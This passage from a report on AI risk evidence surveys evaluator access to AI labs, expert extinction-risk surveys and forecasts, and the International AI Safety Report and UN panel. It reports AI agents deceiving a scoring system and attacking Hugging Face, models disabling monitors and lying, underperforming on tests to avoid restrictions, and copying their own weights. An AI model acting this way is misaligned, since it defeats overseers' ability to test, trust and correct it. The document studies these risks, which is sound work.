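Even this limited access changed the public account. OpenAI (2026) first stated that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Many already had the answers but expected to fail unless they appeared to have found them in the approved way. A developer who believed the first account might protect the answers better but leave the incentive to deceive the scoring system in place.

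OpenAI's updates on the investigation name CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as outside participants but no universities, so they give no evidence that an academic group had comparable access.

### What stands in the way

To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The company may be unable to tell the researcher from a criminal, and may suspend the account under its terms of service or even take legal action. Researchers who depend on the same account for other work have a reason to avoid such tests.

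A second obstacle is that outsiders can usually see only a model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. With grey-box access, evaluators also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine everything inside the model and train it further.

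A test that relies only on a model's answers may miss a dangerous ability that further training would bring out. Academics can look inside open models, as researchers did in the studies of emergent misalignment, but the results may not hold for the most capable closed models. Academics also cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn or altered.

Even specialist evaluators often have little time. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. University researchers who start after release face different limits. A product's safety filters can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can make large samples impractical.

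Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could leak trade secrets, unintentionally carry knowledge between companies, or misuse a model supplied without safety filters. They think companies can manage most of these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Some more ambitious technical solutions, which would let evaluators study a model without seeing its confidential details, are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models.

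The third obstacle is money for computing. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. That is more than 130 times the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent in their study of AI research. The investigators needed so much because they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, as many transcripts were far too long for people to read in full. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were copies of itself.

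### Legal protection and wider access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions if they report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this protection immediately by publishing what they allow and promising not to retaliate.

Computer security offers a precedent, since many companies invite outsiders to report flaws. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, in some cases with rewards. A scheme that covers only security flaws may not protect someone who tests whether a model deceives its users. Reports also end up in several databases, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents fragmented.

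Access programmes can give researchers more access than ordinary customers get, but so far specialist evaluators have received the most extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which private information METR could publish. An OpenAI programme gives trusted security specialists wider use of its models' cyber abilities, but it is meant for people defending computer systems and does not include access to OpenAI's internal records.

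Public computing centres could help academics study large open models, which are expensive to run and even more expensive to train further. They would not solve the problem of access to closed models, because companies keep the weights private. To study those models, researchers would still need the company's permission and money or free credits to pay for use.

The most far-reaching proposal is to place evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning the models. Apollo Research has an interest in the proposal, since it wants to be such an evaluator,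 but the timing of the incident supports its argument. The main model was never intended for release, so a test before release would not have included it.

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to put this into practice. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, as a rule, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. These publication rights are much stronger than those Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

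Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

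OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to speak to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

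None of the evaluators Anthropic has named is a university. Academics can use what METR publishes, but to check its conclusions they would need the underlying records, which even METR's other staff can't see.

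## Surveys and forecasts by experts

Researchers without access to AI companies' internal information can still ask experts what they expect. The answers get a lot of attention. AI Impacts' first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. But a survey measures opinion, and its result depends on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and which kind of average they report.

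### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It writes to every author whose address it can find, doesn't mention risk in the invitation, and pays participants, about $50 each in 2023. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the later two covered six conferences and journals. In 2023, about 20,000 people received an invitation and 2,778 responded. Portfolio reports that for the latest survey, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

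| Survey | Respondents | Median year for machines that outdo people at every task | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The third column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the fourth column, the surveys from 2022 onwards asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

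AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers from AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Anyone who cites them as researchers' current view is citing opinions that were more than 18 months old at publication.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is a smaller change than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave at least 10%. If about two dozen of that 51% had instead answered below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

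The dates are also unstable. Respondents in 2024 gave a median date of 2098 for when every occupation could be automated, 56 years later than their date for machines that outdo people at every task. It is hard to see why automating an occupation would take another half century once machines could do all its tasks better and more cheaply. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. A gap of 69 years also appeared in 2023, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

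### Medians and means

Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 15.2%. If the most worried researcher raises their estimate to 99%, the mean rises to 23% but the median stays at 5%.

The mean answer in 2024 was 18.3%, while the median was 10%, because about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. A newspaper could therefore correctly report either figure, although one is almost twice the other.

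Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on how reliable the high estimates are, which the answers alone don't show. If each expert is equally likely to have the right probability, the mean is the natural way to combine their answers, and ignoring a worried minority would be a mistake. If the extreme answers come mostly from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point, the median is safer.

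A set of medians also doesn't describe the outlook of a typical researcher. The 2016 respondents had to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of very capable machines, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%. These add up to only 80%, which is possible because each median can come from a different respondent.

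### What wording does to the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances in general, 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years.

Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people saw each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group gave the narrower risk a higher probability. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Grace takes the results as a sign of robustness, since every version produced a median of at least 5%. That is partly fair, but the estimate is imprecise, since it doubled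 for the narrower question when it should have fallen.

A much larger framing effect appeared in work on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting contest whose organisers reported on it in 2023. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Its members gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

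This suggests that "5%" may just be how people write "very unlikely". Grace replies that somebody who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that she knows of only one study with this effect. She is probably right that few people round a millionth up to 5%. But the experiment also suggests that some respondents may have no settled number in mind until a question supplies a scale, and her reply doesn't rule that out.

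The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also makes the result hard to interpret. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 that turned the result into a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines went further than the question, which also covered disempowerment without extinction.

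### People who refuse to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and would prefer funding for careful analysis of each risk. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how humanity would die out.

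Grace replies that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about it, and the survey showed this was false. She also points out that half of the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

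Dietterich and Grace are partly addressing different questions. Dietterich is right that a guess about an unspecified machine at an unspecified date isn't a risk analysis, but Grace doesn't claim that it is. She calls the numbers rough estimates and says the proper response is often more dedicated analysis. Her survey can show that the worry is common among researchers even if their numbers are poor forecasts.

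Refusals like Dietterich's could still bias the result, because sceptics who stay away don't pull the median down. A very small informal poll led Grace to think that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents decline for reasons connected with their opinions, though she doubts it is really that many. Suppose it is, and that all of these people would have answered 0%. In 2023 they would have made up about 8.6% of everyone invited. If the actual respondents fairly represent the rest, the true median lies at this point in their ranked answers:

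(50 − 8.6)/(100 − 8.6) ≈ 0.45

The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile instead of the 50th, and according to Grace that answer is still 5%.

The calculation doesn't correct for other differences between those who answered and the roughly 85% who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that the sample leans towards junior people who get less email. AI Impacts found that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to respond and expected less extreme outcomes. It also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often but were more worried, so these biases partly cancel out.

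Respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times also gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence that the figure doesn't come from a sample full of worried enthusiasts. But these respondents had barely thought about the question, so their agreement with everyone else is not very reassuring about the quality of the estimate.

### Probability and worry

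*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worries them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and a further 4.0% were about alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

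Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint server to take part, without offering payment. Of the 4,260 people whose answers it analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The sample is broader than the AI Impacts sample, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Grace compares the 4.3% with the 15% response rate of her own 2023 AI Impacts survey and considers the O'Donovan survey's method weaker in most respects. A low response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't prove there is any, and AI Impacts did more to check who hadn't responded.

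The results of the two surveys are compatible, because someone who names misinformation hasn't said that extinction is improbable. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance and were all nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, the median in a survey like Grace's would be 5%. In a survey like O'Donovan's, it's possible that none of them would name existential risk, because each could choose the harm they can already see.

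O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. The figure shows that existential risk is not what most AI researchers worry about first, but not how likely they think it is, because the survey did not include that question.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It read 3,718 free-text replies and gave each up to three of 51 labels. "Existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate labels. Together they cover at most 8.4% of the answers, nearly as many as misinformation, but the share may be lower because one answer could carry several labels. Merging "misuse" with "malicious use" would raise the combined category to about 20%, so worries about loss of control would remain a minority concern under any reasonable grouping.

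Another pair of results is harder to reconcile. In the summer of 2024, only 9% of the London respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Five months later, half of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. A person who really expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction would need to expect enormous benefits to think they matched the risk. The London respondents may have been thinking of today's AI, and Grace's may not take their own numbers quite seriously. Both explanations are plausible, and each is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single question.

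Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers' views on policy don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may find that intolerable and want to stop, while someone who puts it at 20% may think that stopping would only let a more reckless developer take the lead.

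### The Delphi panel's figures for 2030

Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher numbers over a much shorter period. Of their 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published figure is the panel's mean for the catastrophic level.

Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continues. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, then the centralisation of power at 18.0%. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the panel's average might change if a different group of similar experts were sampled, but does not measure how accurate such experts are.

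The format of the question may have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest figures in the study. The panel did not simply do this, since its average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on the five-point scale, and an even spread would give 3. Still, the same experts might well have given a lower number if asked only for the chance of a catastrophe.

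The threshold adds noise beyond the mismatch between a million deaths and 100 billion dollars. "Severe" harm ends at 10 billion dollars and "catastrophic" harm begins at 100 billion, so each expert had to decide how to classify a loss of 50 billion. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which counted as catastrophic, might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

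The weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap, so the two highest figures may partly measure the same fear. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, refers to a race between developers, which would cause harm mainly by making other disasters on the list more likely.

Recruitment probably matters more than either of these. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) volunteered through a public form or came through outreach in professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who have made a career of studying one danger are likely to think it serious, and in this survey they were the ones who rated it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

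When all the experts were asked to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks, their votes were scattered. Weapons and cyberattacks received votes from 26.8% of the experts, and no other risk received more. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but 20th in the severity ratings. After three rounds of discussion, the experts still disagreed sharply about how much weight to give to catastrophic outcomes.

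The panel agreed more on the value of precautions. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts, it expected the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to fall from 21.5% to 12%, and its average estimate of severity fell for every risk. The study did not specify which efforts, so experts may have pictured different policies.

### Forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting contests. They know less about AI than specialists do, but they have practice in estimating probabilities and checking whether they were right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought both groups together. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities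 than superforecasters do.

One explanation for specialists' higher estimates of extinction risk is that they understand mechanisms that generalists overlook. Another is that people who already think extinction is likely choose to study it. Superforecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because they earned that title on questions that were resolved soon enough to score, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

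Superforecasters take some AI risks seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters also expected faster technical progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' date was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

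The panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the table shows the medians.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Unlike a single number, this format can show when two people disagree about the risk this century only because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. However, anyone who quotes a total must also state how likely each pace is. A forecaster who accepted the figures in the table, and thought that the two paces were equally likely and nothing in between was possible, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

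Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming involved in nearly every route to disaster, including war and pandemics. Respondents could therefore differ on whether a war in which AI helped choose the targets counts as an AI catastrophe.

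The estimates for 2030 are far lower than the Delphi panel's, and much of the difference comes from the size of the disaster. The 2030 estimates are for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's are for a million deaths or a large financial loss. The Delphi panel's recruitment and five-level scale may explain some of the rest, but no study has asked the same people both questions.

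Even careful forecasters can misreport what they asked. In an early LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Each expert had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ a lot. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will agree it is rapid.

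Forecasts become more useful as they come true or fail. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. In 2026, the agents that ran hundreds of experiments for Kirgis and colleagues were already doing similar work. The median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task has moved 19 years closer since 2016. Recent respondents therefore think earlier ones expected progress to be too slow, although the recent answers could be the mistaken ones.

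Small details can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a first release, because the company had already released both models.

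None of these checks can be applied to the question people care about most, which is whether AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can learn within a few years whether their forecasts about software or regulation were too cautious, but a good record on such questions is only indirect evidence of how well they judge the risk of extinction.

### Who is concerned, and who gets asked

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined what correlated with experts' concern about existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academics.

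Many respondents knew little of the theory behind concerns about catastrophic AI risk. When asked about instrumental convergence, the claim that survival and resources help with most goals, 63% said they had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

In Field's survey, respondents who knew the relevant research were more concerned about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

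That is possible, but his data support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also have led people to read about safety, rather than the other way around. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. They were well read on safety and very worried, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation.

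Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news story that didn't mention existential risk, and rated the same statements before and after. The texts made no statistically clear difference. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, one might expect a good argument to shift some opinions. But people learn little from five minutes of reading, and only 87 respondents reached this stage.

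Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the respondents did not divide neatly into two opposing camps. Holding both views is sensible, because a danger can be real even if the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

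A survey's result depends heavily on whom it includes. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A poll mainly of safety researchers would therefore find far more alarm than one of AI researchers in general, even without leading questions.

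In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are useful for learning what some well-placed people believe, but averaging their estimates would not be meaningful.

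Even careful interview studies can be somewhat skewed by how participants are chosen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But seven of the 25 were found through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, so most of them had probably thought about the idea more than their colleagues had. In the broader AI Impacts survey of 2016, half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely wrong than right. Progress in AI over the nine years between the studies may explain part of the difference, and the selection of participants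 may explain some of the rest.

Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff may know more, since they see unreleased models, but they also work among colleagues who are trying to bring about such growth. The comparison is based on nine academics, five of them doctoral students, and eleven current or former employees of the companies.

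## Reviews of the evidence for governments

A review of the evidence assesses published research rather than surveying experts' beliefs, and gives officials who can't read thousands of papers one account to work from. Governments now receive two such reviews of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and a scientific panel at the United Nations published its first report in July 2026.

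### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, according to IISD, an institute that follows international policy. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe how they produced the second:

1. Bengio, as chair, led a team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads.
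2. Specialists outside the team commented on early drafts.
3. The combined draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, to 24 senior researchers, and to 18 industry bodies and 30 civil-society organisations.
4. The writers considered the comments and decided which to use.

A secretariat of nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, supported the work.

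The writers have the final say over the text. Governments nominate people to the advisory panel, which helps shape the scope and comments on drafts, but neither the panel nor the governments can veto any of the wording. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, though it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor.

The published list of nominating bodies consists of 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. The list includes China but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American. Several of those developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still reviewed the draft, as did researchers at American universities.

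The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but in practice its findings can be hard to distinguish from recommendations. Its summary states that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust. This is a finding about what works, but an official will conclude from it that safeguards should be layered, and IISD told its readers that the report "recommends" this.

### What the February 2026 edition found

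Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. They write that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers trace this disagreement to different views on the three conditions for loss of control (capability, tendency and deployment). They don't say how many experts hold each view.

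The laboratory evidence was mixed. Some models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Others scored worse than usual on capability tests when informed that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and they lost track of long tasks. Loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this.

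The review's chapter on loss of control covers only what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. The review discusses the passive kind, in which people come to rely too much on AI, only in part and under the heading "human autonomy". An official who looks up loss of control will therefore find little of the case for gradual disempowerment.

Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help with biological and chemical weapons substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. They can't tell whether current tests overstate or understate the danger. Testers usually examine one tool at a time, but an attacker could combine several, and some developers withhold results they consider too sensitive. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing experts faster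 or lets novices do what they couldn't before.

The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The writers express confidence mostly in ordinary phrases such as "early evidence suggests", and each chapter on a risk has a passage on gaps in the evidence. Readers learn what kind of study supports a claim, but not how probable the writers think it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns probabilities to certain words, so that "likely" means at least 66%. Such a scale would be hard to apply to loss of control, for which no frequencies exist, but the writers would have had to state whether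 "plausible" means 1% or 30%.

Because a yearly edition dates quickly, the team also publishes shorter updates. One in October 2025 discussed recent advances in capabilities and their implications, according to a wiki entry, *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition covered such advances, including agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

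### What later evidence has overtaken

Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. Several of their findings already need correcting.

| Finding in February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| There is little evidence that interacting agents collude or fail together outside the laboratory | In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, coordinating through a message board they had improvised |
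| Agents fail at longer tasks and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles | The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help |
| AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing | Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers |
| Controlled studies suggest that AI helps with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone | Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices in a real laboratory |

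Only the last row makes the danger look smaller, and only slightly, because the trial was small and used older models. The row on longer tasks shows that models can keep working for longer, but not that their research judgement has improved.

The Hugging Face attack matters most for the judgement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues had supported that judgement by observing that models showed the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms and in specific laboratory settings, where they typically failed in basic ways or were detected. The attack weakens that support, but the judgement may still hold, because nobody has shown that regaining control was extremely costly or impossible for OpenAI.

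### The United Nations panel

Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and serve three-year terms as individuals. No country has more than two members, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

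The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). That was less than five months after the members' term began and just before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. The panel must report every year.

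The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a much wider scope than the *International AI Safety Report*. It covers benefits as well as risks, and pays particular attention to countries that use AI without building it. It notes, for instance, that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

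Little of the summary concerns catastrophe, but the wording is strong. The members warn that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the means of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They add that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can guarantee agents will obey instructions. The summary gives no probabilities. It is consistent with the February judgement that AI systems were too weak to escape human control, because a system can be too weak to escape even without reliable safeguards.

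The two procedures differ mainly in the role of governments. They nominate people to comment on a draft of the *International AI Safety Report*, whereas the General Assembly appoints the UN report's authors, who have full discretion over the text. These authors describe the result as a "broad consensus" and don't expect every member to endorse every point. They also plan shorter thematic briefs between the annual reports.

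Agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the first and members of the second. Both texts describe the position of governments as an "evidence dilemma". Overlapping groups that read the same studies will often reach the same conclusion, even when the studies are wrong.

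### The comparison with climate science

Supporters of international AI reviews often look to the IPCC, which has assessed climate research since 1988.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Hundreds of scientists, mostly nominated by governments |
| Governments' power over the text | Their nominees comment | None after appointment | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
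| Rhythm | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with briefs in between | A full assessment every five to eight years |

The climate timetable would be useless for AI. A seven-year cycle that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Even a yearly report struggles. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the half-hour tasks of the February edition followed that trend, a year after the evidence closed they would have grown to

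30 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 98 minutes at the slower rate, or 30 × 2^(12/4) = 240 minutes at the faster one.

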